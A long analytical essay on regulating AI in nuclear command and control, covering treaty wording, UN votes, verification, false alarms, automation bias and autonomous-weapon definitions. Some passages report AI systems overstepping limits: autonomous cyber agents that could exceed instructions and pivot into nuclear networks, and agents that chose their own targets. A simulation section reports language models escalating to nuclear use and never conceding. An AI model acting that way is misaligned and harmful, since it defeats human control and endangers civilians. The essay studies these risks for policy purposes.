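Someone then has to assess whether the signal indicates a real attack and, if so, what kind. AI could compare data from several sensors and estimate how likely an attack is. The usual proposal is a human check. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* explains that a human "in the loop" has historically meant a person who verifies and analyses information from the nuclear command system.

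How much a person can verify depends on the time available. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistani air bases, one of them close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues recount that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. In that time an officer can do little more than read the screen. Presenters at the FAS workshop worried more about outputs that are meant for rapid decisions and that nobody can check than about outputs people can check without time pressure. A rule based on this distinction would depend on time as well as function. It might let AI assess a slow build-up of forces but not a missile a minute away.

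AI could also advise leaders by listing possible responses. It might choose new targets as a war went on, which planners call *adaptive targeting*. Kimball wants a ban on using AI to select targets, both in war plans made in peacetime and in adaptive targeting. Shanahan's minimum is less strict than a ban. He wants American leaders to require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Leaders would then know to ask where the advice came from, though they could still rely on bad advice.

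Authorising the use of nuclear weapons is the step from which nearly everyone wants machines banned outright. An AI system could in principle order retaliation after an attack had killed a country's leaders. Kimball, Jiang, the UN General Assembly and the American and Chinese presidents in office in 2024 have all rejected letting a machine take this decision.

The order must then reach submarines, missile silos and bombers. AI could route messages around damaged links or detect an intruder on the network. Kimball proposes automated "firebreaks" that would block any step towards nuclear use unless a person had approved it. A clause that banned machines from acting without a human would also ban these firebreaks, so the agreement has to distinguish automation that can stop a launch from automation that can start one.

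The last stage is guidance, where AI can help a missile navigate, recognise its target and avoid defences. The BrahMos missiles that India fired reportedly had AI-based guidance, though they carried conventional warheads. Kimball's list has no separate rule for guidance, and a human check would be hard to apply because a missile in flight may be out of contact.

Few people want to regulate the routine work that supports all these steps. One presenter at the FAS workshop described logistics and predictive maintenance as low-risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also describes opportunities for AI in planning and maintenance, and Shanahan expects AI to be valuable in weapon safety. But American doctrine counts maintenance and supply as "force management", one of the functions of nuclear command. A clause requiring human oversight of all NC3 systems could therefore apply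 to a program that orders spare parts.

### Whether AI is already in use

Experts disagree about how much nuclear forces use AI today, which affects what those forces would have to give up under an agreement. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. The FAS workshop that year concluded that AI was already in some of them.

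The disagreement has continued. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* says the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to add AI tools to nuclear command and control. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* replies that armed forces are spending billions on AI, but not on using it in nuclear decisions. It quotes a study's view that nuclear command has for decades involved "automation but not autonomy".

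Both descriptions could be accurate, since they partly concern different things. A program that filters noise out of a radar signal is AI on some definitions and ordinary software on others. It is also part of nuclear command but not of a nuclear decision. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress that AI was "integral" to its mission because it helps analyse vast amounts of data. That analysis could be anything from sorting weather reports to interpreting a rival's missile movements. Negotiators would have to settle such questions of definition before states could declare what they have.

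### Three ways to word the promise

Governments have already tried several wordings. The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 called for human control only over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". France, Britain and the United States had gone further in a 2022 paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), promising "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly went further still in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution on AI in nuclear command that demanded "human control and oversight" over the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons".

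The texts differ mainly in what is to be controlled: a decision, the actions around it, or whole systems. Read literally, they cover the following functions.

| Function | Biden–Xi statement | French, British and American pledge | UN resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an attack | No | Yes, where critical to informing leaders | Yes, if radars and satellites count as NC3 |
| Assessing it | No | Yes | Yes |
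| Advising leaders | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Authorising use | Yes | Yes, by implication | Yes |
| Carrying orders | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guiding weapons | No | Perhaps, as part of "executing" | Perhaps, if guidance counts as NC3 |
| Maintenance and supply | No | Rarely | Yes, on the American definition |

Advice is the hardest case under the 2024 Biden–Xi statement. Suppose an AI system gives a president three options and leaves out waiting for more information. The president still makes the decision, but the system has already made part of it. The statement does not clearly forbid this.

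An agreement would also have to define "critical", "involvement" and "human control". Under the three-country pledge, each government can judge for itself which actions are "critical". "Involvement" is weaker than "control", since an officer who only watches a screen is arguably involved. Su and colleagues warn that governments may mean different things by "human control". One may mean that the machine cannot act until a person approves (a human *in the loop*), and another that it acts unless a person stops it (a human *on the loop*).

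The UN text applies to NC3 systems "including those that integrate" AI, so it also covers older automation, and nobody has to decide whether a radar filter is AI. But a separate paragraph urges only "nuclear-weapon States" to publish their policies. In NPT usage, that term means the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, so India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could argue that the paragraph doesn't apply to them.

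Governments have also changed their wording. Shanahan notes that the 2022 pledge did not mention AI. An early draft of an American declaration on military AI repeated the pledge, but the State Department removed it from the published version. Kimball records that the United States brought similar words back in its 2026 report to an NPT review conference, promising to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for decisions to "initiate or terminate" nuclear use. In its own report, Russia promised that human involvement and judgment would "play a decisive role", but did not specify which functions humans would perform.

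### How the wider wording fared at the UN

Mexico proposed the UN resolution, which the General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from an international studies school in Singapore, reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no country with nuclear weapons voted in favour.

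France gave the reasons for three of the opponents, itself, Britain and the United States, in its *Explanation of vote* (2025). They thought the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits, and they repeated their own pledge on human control. Israel explained some of its other votes on nuclear resolutions in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) but did not mention this one.

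India's explanation at the same meeting is the clearest evidence that the wider wording reduced support. India accepted the narrower principle that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, which is roughly what Biden and Xi had agreed. It abstained because it considered AI in NC3 a complex subject without shared concepts, thought AI might improve these systems, and did not want to stigmatise a whole technology.

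The American vote is weaker evidence. The United States agreed to the narrow wording under Biden and voted against the wide wording under Trump, so the change of president may explain the difference better than the change in wording. On the same day, it opposed a resolution on military AI in general, which it had supported in 2024. According to Bjertén and Varella (2025) in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, it objected that the general resolution might lead to centralised global control of AI. A government with that view might well reject a narrow UN text too.

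France and Britain's own pledge covers almost every step from warning to launch, so breadth alone does not explain their objection to the General Assembly text either. They made the pledge voluntarily but did not want the Assembly to demand it, at least in a text with so little about AI's benefits.

The resolution on military AI in general passed by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. It won the support of 94% of the countries that voted or abstained, compared with 69% for the nuclear resolution. Although its subject was much broader, the general resolution won more support, probably because it mainly arranged talks while the nuclear one demanded something of particular countries.

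Some supporters also criticized the text. Switzerland voted yes but said the text did not address what human control means for nuclear weapons. Egypt regretted that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious to seek agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it. Mexico's concessions won some votes, including Switzerland's, but none from the countries whose systems the resolution concerns.

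### What happened in 2026

The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026, and RSIS considers this platform for further talks its main achievement. The NPT review conference in May ended without an agreed outcome. The 2025 resolution on military AI had arranged a separate UN exchange on that subject, which Kimball describes as inconclusive.

On 4 December 2026, at the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the treaty's 75 parties called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control*, 2026). Their warning about AI names early-warning systems, so it clearly covers radars and satellites. But the parties have all renounced nuclear weapons, so they have no nuclear command systems to put under human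 control. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference. The president of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons said it had still influenced them, and pointed to new British and French steps concerning victims of nuclear tests. Paying compensation for past tests is a much smaller concession than changing how a country's nuclear forces work.

### AI that attacks another country's nuclear command

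A state could keep humans in charge of its own weapons and still use AI to attack a rival's nuclear command. Sisson and Jiang address this danger in *Advancing human control of military AI*, which Brookings published in September 2026, shortly before a meeting between Trump and Xi. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have held since 2019.

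Sisson's rule that only humans may start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems would also protect strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The country under attack might have only minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered it, according to The Straits Times.

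Jiang's red lines would cover both launch decisions and autonomous attacks on nuclear command. Jiang also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare. One country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity on its network, and the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Jiang therefore proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

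The existing military hotline is a discouraging precedent. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. Jiang is worried about events that unfold in minutes, so a hotline for AI incidents would help only if the officers who answered it could speak before the leadership had settled on a response.

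Sisson's rule depends on what it means to start an attack. An officer might order an AI agent to break into an air-defence network, and the agent might then move into a nuclear one on its own. A human would have started the operation without choosing the nuclear target. This is a realistic worry after the Hugging Face incident, when AI agents chose their own targets. Negotiators could require human approval for each new target, or keep autonomous agents out of any network connected to NC3. The second option works only if attackers know which networks those are, but a government that published the list would show its rival which networks to target.

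Both proposals also leave a state free to attack NC3 when a person gives the order. A ban on all cyberattacks against NC3 would be simpler to check. The victim would still have to identify the attacker, but would not have to determine whether an officer or a program had chosen the target. States would give up more under such a ban, because their armed forces might want the option of disabling a rival's NC3 in a war. Neither the United States nor China has publicly endorsed even the narrower proposals.

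### Why agreement may be easier here

Perry World House argued in November 2026 that there may be more room for agreement on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons than on other parts of either field. Traditional nuclear arms control has stalled, and New START's two-country model does not suit a world with three major nuclear powers. But concern about AI has created diplomatic momentum, and the centre hopes that nuclear diplomacy can "piggyback" on it. It also wants to take account of what Beijing might accept when designing measures.

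Public positions give this argument some support. The United States, Russia, China, France and Britain have all affirmed human control over nuclear use in some form. India also affirmed it when abstaining in a UN vote. Su and colleagues report that Pakistan endorsed a 2024 document from a summit on military AI that includes human control in nuclear decisions. That makes seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries, all except Israel and North Korea.

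These countries also have selfish reasons to keep the promise. According to AI Frontiers, authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to hand important decisions to anyone else. They would therefore give up almost nothing by accepting a ban on machine launch. In China, for example, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a launch.

Governments find it easy to disavow AI that launches nuclear weapons, but Perry World House acknowledges that they have not formally renounced it. Shanahan considers a formal agreement unlikely in the near term. Su and colleagues warn that states could change their positions if they come to value responding at machine speed. Kimball regards national policies as inadequate because a government can change them. A treaty would make such changes harder, which is a reason to want one, though a cautious government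 may avoid it for the same reason.

Perry World House's argument that armed forces adopt AI slowly enough for rules to last holds better for some functions than for others. A rule that only a person may order a launch will not become outdated, however capable AI becomes, but a rule requiring a person to check assessments of an attack could become outdated quickly. If software became clearly better than officers at reading sensor data, officers would have less and less reason to overrule it, and the check could become a formality. Armed forces change their organisation slowly, but they might be able to replace the model inside a warning system without reorganising.

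### Systems with two jobs

Any rule that covers detection and assessment would also affect conventional war. Su and colleagues describe China's growing network of warning sensors, which includes satellites, over-the-horizon radars, and radars designed to find stealth aircraft or low-flying cruise missiles. They believe the data goes to joint theatre command posts, which would also direct a conventional war. A treaty that restricted AI in China's nuclear warning might therefore also restrict the software that helps Chinese commanders spot ordinary bombers.

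The United States plans to connect nuclear and conventional command. Under a nuclear agreement, it would have to make one of two substantial concessions: accept limits on AI across a large part of its armed forces, or keep nuclear command separate and give up some of the benefits of connecting them. Shanahan adds that many sensors and networks outside NC3 feed information into it, so AI could influence a nuclear decision without being in any system that a nuclear agreement covered.

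Negotiators could limit a rule to systems that serve only nuclear forces. But this would give governments a reason to combine nuclear and conventional systems, because the rule would not cover a sensor that served both kinds of forces.

### Inspecting a nuclear command system

Nobody has shown how a rival could check these promises. The forbidden software would run on secret networks, where satellites cannot detect it. To find out whether AI assesses warnings, an inspector would need to examine the code, the program's input data and what officers see on their screens. The same inspection would reveal how the country detects an attack, and possibly how to keep it from detecting one. The country would also have to worry that inspectors might use their equipment to tamper with the system. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that a country would refuse inspection in such a case.

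The tools for checking data centres do not help much. Amodo's method relies on tapping network cables, and no government is likely to let a rival's device copy traffic on the network that carries its launch orders.

Physical separation, as Kimball proposes, is probably the easiest of these limits to inspect, because it is easier to check that a cable is missing than that a line of code is. Two governments could in theory show each other that their warning computers had no direct link to the equipment that sends launch orders. But each would have to believe that it had seen all the equipment, and there might be a lot of it, given the Air Force's hundred-odd systems. Separation also would not address the case of an officer who reads a warning on one computer and obeys it by using another.

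Weaker measures require less trust. The UN resolution encourages governments to publish their policies and tell other states how they carry them out, "without prejudice to national security". Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of experts. Such reports could reveal honest differences, such as two governments using "human control" for opposite arrangements, though they would not expose a government that lied. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states jointly identify the features of AI systems that they find destabilising, which they could do without letting anyone inspect the systems.

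The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* points to another measure, the *fail-safe review*, which the 2026 Rome Declaration recommends. In such a review, a country searches its own nuclear systems for ways that an accident or an intruder could lead to a launch. Fixing these flaws benefits the country even if its rivals do nothing, so it does not need to inspect their systems first.

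## How much nuclear danger would a nuclear agreement remove?

A nuclear agreement would remove only the dangers that involve the systems it covers, even if every government complied. Lonergan warns that AI brings new risks even if neither the United States nor China ever lets a machine control the use of nuclear weapons. AI could make nuclear war more likely in at least five ways, some of which start outside nuclear command.

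The table compares two possible rules. The launch rule requires a person to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The NC3 rule requires human control over every step in nuclear command, from the sensors to the orders.

| How AI could lead to nuclear war | Effect of the launch rule | Effect of the NC3 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A false warning convinces a government that it is under attack | Helps only if a machine would otherwise have launched by itself | Helps if the person checking has other evidence |
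| A leader trusts bad advice from a machine | None | Helps if the advice comes from inside NC3 |
| AI finds hidden submarines or mobile missiles | None | None |
| A cyberattack blinds or corrupts a warning network | None | Little, unless the rule also covers attacks on other countries' systems |
| A conventional war moves too fast for diplomacy | None | Little or none |

### False warnings

In the simplest case, a warning system reports an attack that isn't happening. Officers believe it and tell their leader, who has a few minutes to decide whether to launch before the missiles would land. The leader launches, and the other country retaliates. AI could start this by misreading sensor data, or make it harder to stop by overstating the certainty of its warnings.

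Computers have already produced such warnings without AI. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed a huge Soviet missile strike because a test scenario had got into the live display. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained the event to President Jimmy Carter in a memo that accompanies Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers noticed that the warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches. Radars also detected nothing, although the display showed more than 200 missiles approaching from submarines. An emergency conference of officers ruled the warning false in less than six minutes.

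Other accounts are less comforting. According to a headline from the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning that an attack was under way. Brown's memo indicates that the matter had already been resolved by then. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary. In Gates's account, the White House aide William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report about 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. A minute before he planned to call Carter, Odom phoned again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

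Herbert Lin of Stanford University argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 warning for a real attack. A realistic training tape contains everything the sensors would report in an attack, so only somebody who looked beyond that data could tell the two apart. Brown's memo suggests that this depends on where the AI gets its data, because the scenario reached NORAD's display but not the satellites and radars. Software that read the display's feed would have misread the scenario as an attack, but if it read the sensors directly, it could have detected the contradiction as quickly as the officers did.

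A similar check worked in June 1980, when a faulty NORAD computer inserted the digit 2 into messages that should have contained only zeros. Displays at other command centres showed 2 missiles, then 200, then more than 2,000. Bomber crews started their engines on 3 June and again on 6 June. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), duty officers suspected an error from the start because the same displays showed no signals from the sensors.

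The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 was more dangerous because the fault lay in the satellite warning system itself, which reported five American missiles. Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* recounts that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false mainly because a real American attack would have begun with far more. A program trained only on sensor readings would lack the knowledge of strategy behind that argument. A language model could make the same argument, since it has learned from plenty of writing about nuclear war, but nobody knows whether it would do so reliably.

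A launch rule would have changed nothing in these cases, because people already controlled the launch. An NC3 rule would have required a check that officers were already making. The rule would do more good in the future by stopping governments from removing the check as their software improves. But the check is useful only if officers have an independent source of evidence and enough time to consult it. The political situation matters too. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argues that officers might have reacted more drastically if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious dispute with Moscow.

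Better software could reduce the number of false alarms and still increase the danger. In a simplified form:

mistaken launches per year = false alarms per year × chance that people act on each one

Suppose AI cuts the number of serious false alarms to a quarter, but officers come to trust it and are ten times as likely to act on each one. Mistaken launches would then be two and a half times as likely. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a government needs to know how its officers respond to an AI they trust, as well as how accurate it is.

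### Trusting a machine too much

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for it among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadet then received advice that supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The study compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

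In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0% of the time. These figures include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, according to a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people distrust AI more often than they trust it too much. This second finding is doubtful because the researchers counted anyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice. They analysed 516 rounds for the cadets, close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45% probably includes many people whose first answer was already correct.

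The cadets' lower error rate is mildly encouraging, since their training may explain it. Perry World House argues that the military consequences of AI depend more on organisations than on what any one model can do, and organisations can change their training. But the test was much easier than judging a nuclear warning. Cadets could look at the picture again, while an officer may have little to look at except the machine's conclusion. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser, human or machine, as extensively tested. Any government would test its nuclear warning software extensively, so its officers would probably be more willing to accept its rare mistakes.

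Knowing a little about AI may make people more likely to over-rely on it than knowing almost nothing. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), the study of 9,000 adults from which the public sample came, found that people with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Overreliance appeared among people who knew somewhat more, and levelled off among those who knew the most. A president who has used a chatbot but never studied its errors could easily belong to the middle group.

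People also make fatal mistakes by ignoring machines. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress. A rule that gives people the final decision would not prevent this kind of error.

Bad advice can influence a leader long before anyone considers a launch. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their suspicions, and its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise. The launch rule would not have applied, because the program did not control any weapons.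 Even the NC3 rule might not have applied, since a government could call such a program an intelligence tool rather than part of nuclear command.

### Language models in simulated crises

A leader today could ask a general-purpose language model for advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three such models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, each player predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both players chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

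At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, a player threatened a full strategic attack. In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight available concessions. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes escalating players' actions turned it into all-out war.

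Much of this behaviour may come from the rules of the game. The player who escalated further gained territory, and a player with enough territory won. Deaths did not affect who won. Conceding therefore lost territory, and a model trying to win had good reason to use nuclear weapons. Payne also told the models to play leaders with particular personalities, one of them with a high tolerance for risk, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again.

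The rules do not fully explain the results, because the models behaved differently under them. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis with no deadline, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side used a nuclear weapon. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of all its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

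Such a simulation cannot show how likely a real government is to start a nuclear war. Payne had no human players under the same rules for comparison, and a real leader has a population to lose and colleagues who can object. Twenty-one games are also too few for precise rates, and developers have since replaced all three models. But the simulation can reveal ways a model's advice might fail. A government that tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without deadlines would have thought it cautious, and might have learned otherwise when time was running out in a real crisis.

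The launch rule would let a president follow such advice, as long as the president gave the launch order. The NC3 rule could keep the model out of official command systems, or require people to check what it recommends. Neither rule would stop an aide from consulting the model on an ordinary computer and presenting its advice as their own.

### Dangers that begin outside nuclear command

Nuclear-armed submarines deter an attack because they can retaliate even if everything on land is destroyed. If AI could find them by combining data from many sensors, their owner would fear losing its ability to retaliate and might prepare to launch at the first warning. Its rival might be tempted to strike first, and each side's fear would make the other's worse. Missiles on mobile launchers could become vulnerable in the same way.

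The tracking would have to be extremely good. Suppose a country has four missile submarines at sea and its rival has an independent 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. The chance of destroying all four is 0.9^4, or about 66%, which leaves about a one-in-three chance of nuclear retaliation. If the chance for each submarine is 50%, the chance of destroying all four falls to about 6%. But the chances may not be independent, because a breakthrough might expose all four submarines at once.

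In *Reducing Strategic Risks of Advanced Computing Technologies*, Rand (2023) cautions that it is unclear how far better data processing could threaten such forces in practice. But a government might act on the belief that its rival can find its submarines, and it has no way to verify how good the rival's software is. Neither of the two rules would help, because the AI is part of the system that hunts submarines, not the one that commands nuclear weapons. An agreement that covered this AI would have to restrict software that navies also use to find ordinary submarines. Lin thinks such an agreement is very unlikely, because rivals could not verify it.

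Cyberattacks on warning networks could lead to war in two ways. The country under attack might lose its ability to detect incoming missiles, assume a strike was about to follow, and launch while it still could. The attacker might become overconfident if it believed it had disabled the other side's nuclear command. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games with military officers, officials and academics in which some groups had a way to break into their opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of those groups launched a nuclear attack. The figure does not show how many would have launched one without this access, but it is alarmingly high for people with relevant experience.

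Rand expects AI to strengthen cyberattacks by making them more persistent. Keeping nuclear networks off the internet would not fully protect them. The United States and Israel used a computer worm, Stuxnet, to damage Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, which had no internet connection. Sisson's rule against letting AI start such attacks would at most prevent intrusions that no person had ordered.

A conventional war could also become nuclear without any AI in nuclear command. Lin imagines an AI system authorized to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also served nuclear forces, their owner might take the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. Military AI already allows forces to attack more targets in less time. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit of twenty people, using the Maven Smart System, matched the work of a targeting team that had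 needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. In the war against Iran, the system reportedly brought information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

At that speed, an army could destroy many radars and command posts before the two governments had spoken, even if they had a working hotline. Limits on particular military uses of AI, such as a rule against autonomous attacks on satellites, would address this danger more directly than a rule about who launches nuclear weapons.

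### What a broad ban would give up

A stricter version of the NC3 rule would ban AI from nuclear command instead of requiring people to control it. This would remove some dangers but also some benefits. Schwartz and Horowitz note that AI could reduce false alarms and missed attacks, and that earlier warning would give leaders more time to think. Lin suggests that AI could also help with maintenance and, in peacetime, work out good flight paths for cruise missiles.

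Some uses of AI could strengthen human control of nuclear weapons. The US Defense Department continuously checks the people who work with these weapons for signs of unreliability, such as drug use, financial trouble or security violations. Lin proposes using AI to search the large amount of incoming information and flag cases for a person to review. AI could also help guards confirm someone's identity, for example from the way they walk. A ban on all AI in nuclear command would probably rule out these uses, even though they would make an unauthorised launch harder.

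The value of better warning depends on a country's weapons and plans. Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable to a first strike, so a government may plan to launch them before an attack arrives. A government without such missiles could wait for the first explosion before deciding, so a false warning would be less dangerous. Changing the weapons could therefore remove some of the danger that people hope to remove by regulating the AI, though Lin takes no position on whether the United States should give up its silo missiles.

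Lin favours limits that states impose on themselves. A government doesn't need its rival's agreement to keep unreliable software out of its own nuclear forces, and it has a strong interest in doing so because its own mistakes could destroy it. Lin considers a use of AI less risky when more of these conditions hold:

- A mistake would do little harm.
- Businesses already use AI for something similar.
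- People have enough time to review the output.
- Someone can check the output against known facts.
- The rest of the system can work without the AI.
- A separate safeguard can limit the damage if the AI fails.

Predicting when a part will fail meets most of these conditions, but judging whether a missile attack is under way meets few. A mistake could kill millions of people, officers have only minutes to review the result, and there is almost no data on real nuclear attacks to test the software against. Attack warning may therefore be one of the riskiest uses of AI in nuclear command as well as the most beneficial. The third and fifth conditions suggest a compromise in which AI provides an additional assessment while officers keep separate sensors and the ability to work without it.

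Self-imposed limits are well suited to preventing false warnings and bad advice, because a government can fix those problems in its own systems. They do not stop a rival from learning to find that government's submarines. Like any national policy, they are also easy to drop, and a government may be most inclined to drop them when it is frightened.

### Whether a launch pledge is empty

Lin writes that "no serious proposal has emerged" to let a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons. If this is right, a pledge not to do so removes no present danger. Governments could also use the pledge to look responsible while they add AI to warning and planning systems, where the risks are larger.

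There is some reason to take the pledge more seriously, because automating parts of nuclear retaliation has been tried before and has had serious advocates. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, in case an American strike killed its leaders. When switched on, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected them and could not communicate with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to junior officers in a protected bunker. In 2019 two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States might need an AI-based "automated strategic response system", though few experts agreed with them.

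Governments may also see an advantage in automation. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, since carrying it out would probably be suicidal. Handing the decision to a machine could make the threat more believable, because the leader could no longer back down. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO countries that might help Estonia. The results were inconsistent, but they found at least some evidence in all three groups that a nuclear threat was more believable or more effective when an automated system would carry it out.

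The pledge has a purpose even if no government now plans to break it. A future leader who wanted to frighten a rival with an automated system would have to announce it, and would therefore break the pledge openly. Officials who opposed the system could also cite the pledge. The pledge would be less effective against a system that a government built quietly to guarantee retaliation, because other countries might never find out.

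The wording of a pledge also affects which systems it excludes. Perimeter left the final decision to people, so it would arguably have satisfied the Biden–Xi statement. But those people would have been officers in a bunker, cut off from their leaders, with little information beyond what the system gave them. A pledge meant to exclude such a system would have to specify who may decide and what information they must have access to.

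The launch pledge would be hardest to keep in a crisis. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that a country is more likely to automate its warning systems or its launch procedures if it fears losing its nuclear command. AI that could find its missiles or break into its networks would increase that fear. The pledge does not cover these uses of AI, yet they could give a government its strongest reason to abandon the pledge.

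## Which military uses could be restricted, and in what words?

Limits on particular uses of AI could address dangers that a nuclear agreement would not cover, such as an autonomous attack on satellites, if negotiators can describe those uses in words an army could follow. Negotiators have done the most drafting on autonomous weapons. Since 2014, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have met in Geneva to discuss weapons that choose their own targets. The convention's protocols already restrict mines and incendiary weapons and ban blinding lasers.

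### Defining a weapon by what it does

The usual definition describes what the weapon does, not what it contains. The US Defense Department's version, quoted in Sari (2026), covers a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". "Engage" here means attack. A person still switches the weapon on and may decide where to send it. But, as the Turkish broadcaster Anews explains, that person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

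The definition does not mention AI. Sari's example is the Phalanx, a gun that has defended American warships since 1980. It searches for incoming threats, evaluates them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them, without an operator's input during the engagement. A remotely piloted drone might contain much more AI, but it isn't an autonomous weapon if the pilot chooses the target and fires.

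There are good reasons to leave AI out of the definition. A bystander is in danger because nobody has looked at the target, whatever technique the software uses. Leaving AI out also means negotiators don't have to agree on which software counts as AI. But the resulting definition is broad. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), report critics' complaint that it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. It also covers the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the late 1980s that seeks out radars. States are unlikely to give up weapons they have relied on for decades.

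The definition can also be too narrow. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, one influential version counts only systems that expand their own capabilities beyond human expectations without human intervention. That would exclude most weapons now in service or close to it.

In September 2026 the chair of the Geneva expert group, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said that whether a system meets the group's definition depends on what it "is capable of", not on its purpose or main function, according to a United Nations transcript. A government therefore could not exempt a drone by saying it was designed for human control if the drone could also attack by itself.

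In den Bosch also explained when a person, rather than the weapon, has chosen the target. An officer who picks out a particular enemy formation has chosen a "specific group of targets", which apparently takes the weapon outside the definition. If the officer instead permits attacks on any tank in a valley, the weapon stays within the definition because the officer has chosen only a category. Real cases will fall between the two. If an officer marks a column of ten trucks and two more join before the drones arrive, it is unclear who chose the last two.

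### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

The definition is so broad that few governments want to ban everything it covers. Most treaty proposals would prohibit some autonomous weapons and set conditions on the use of others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people.

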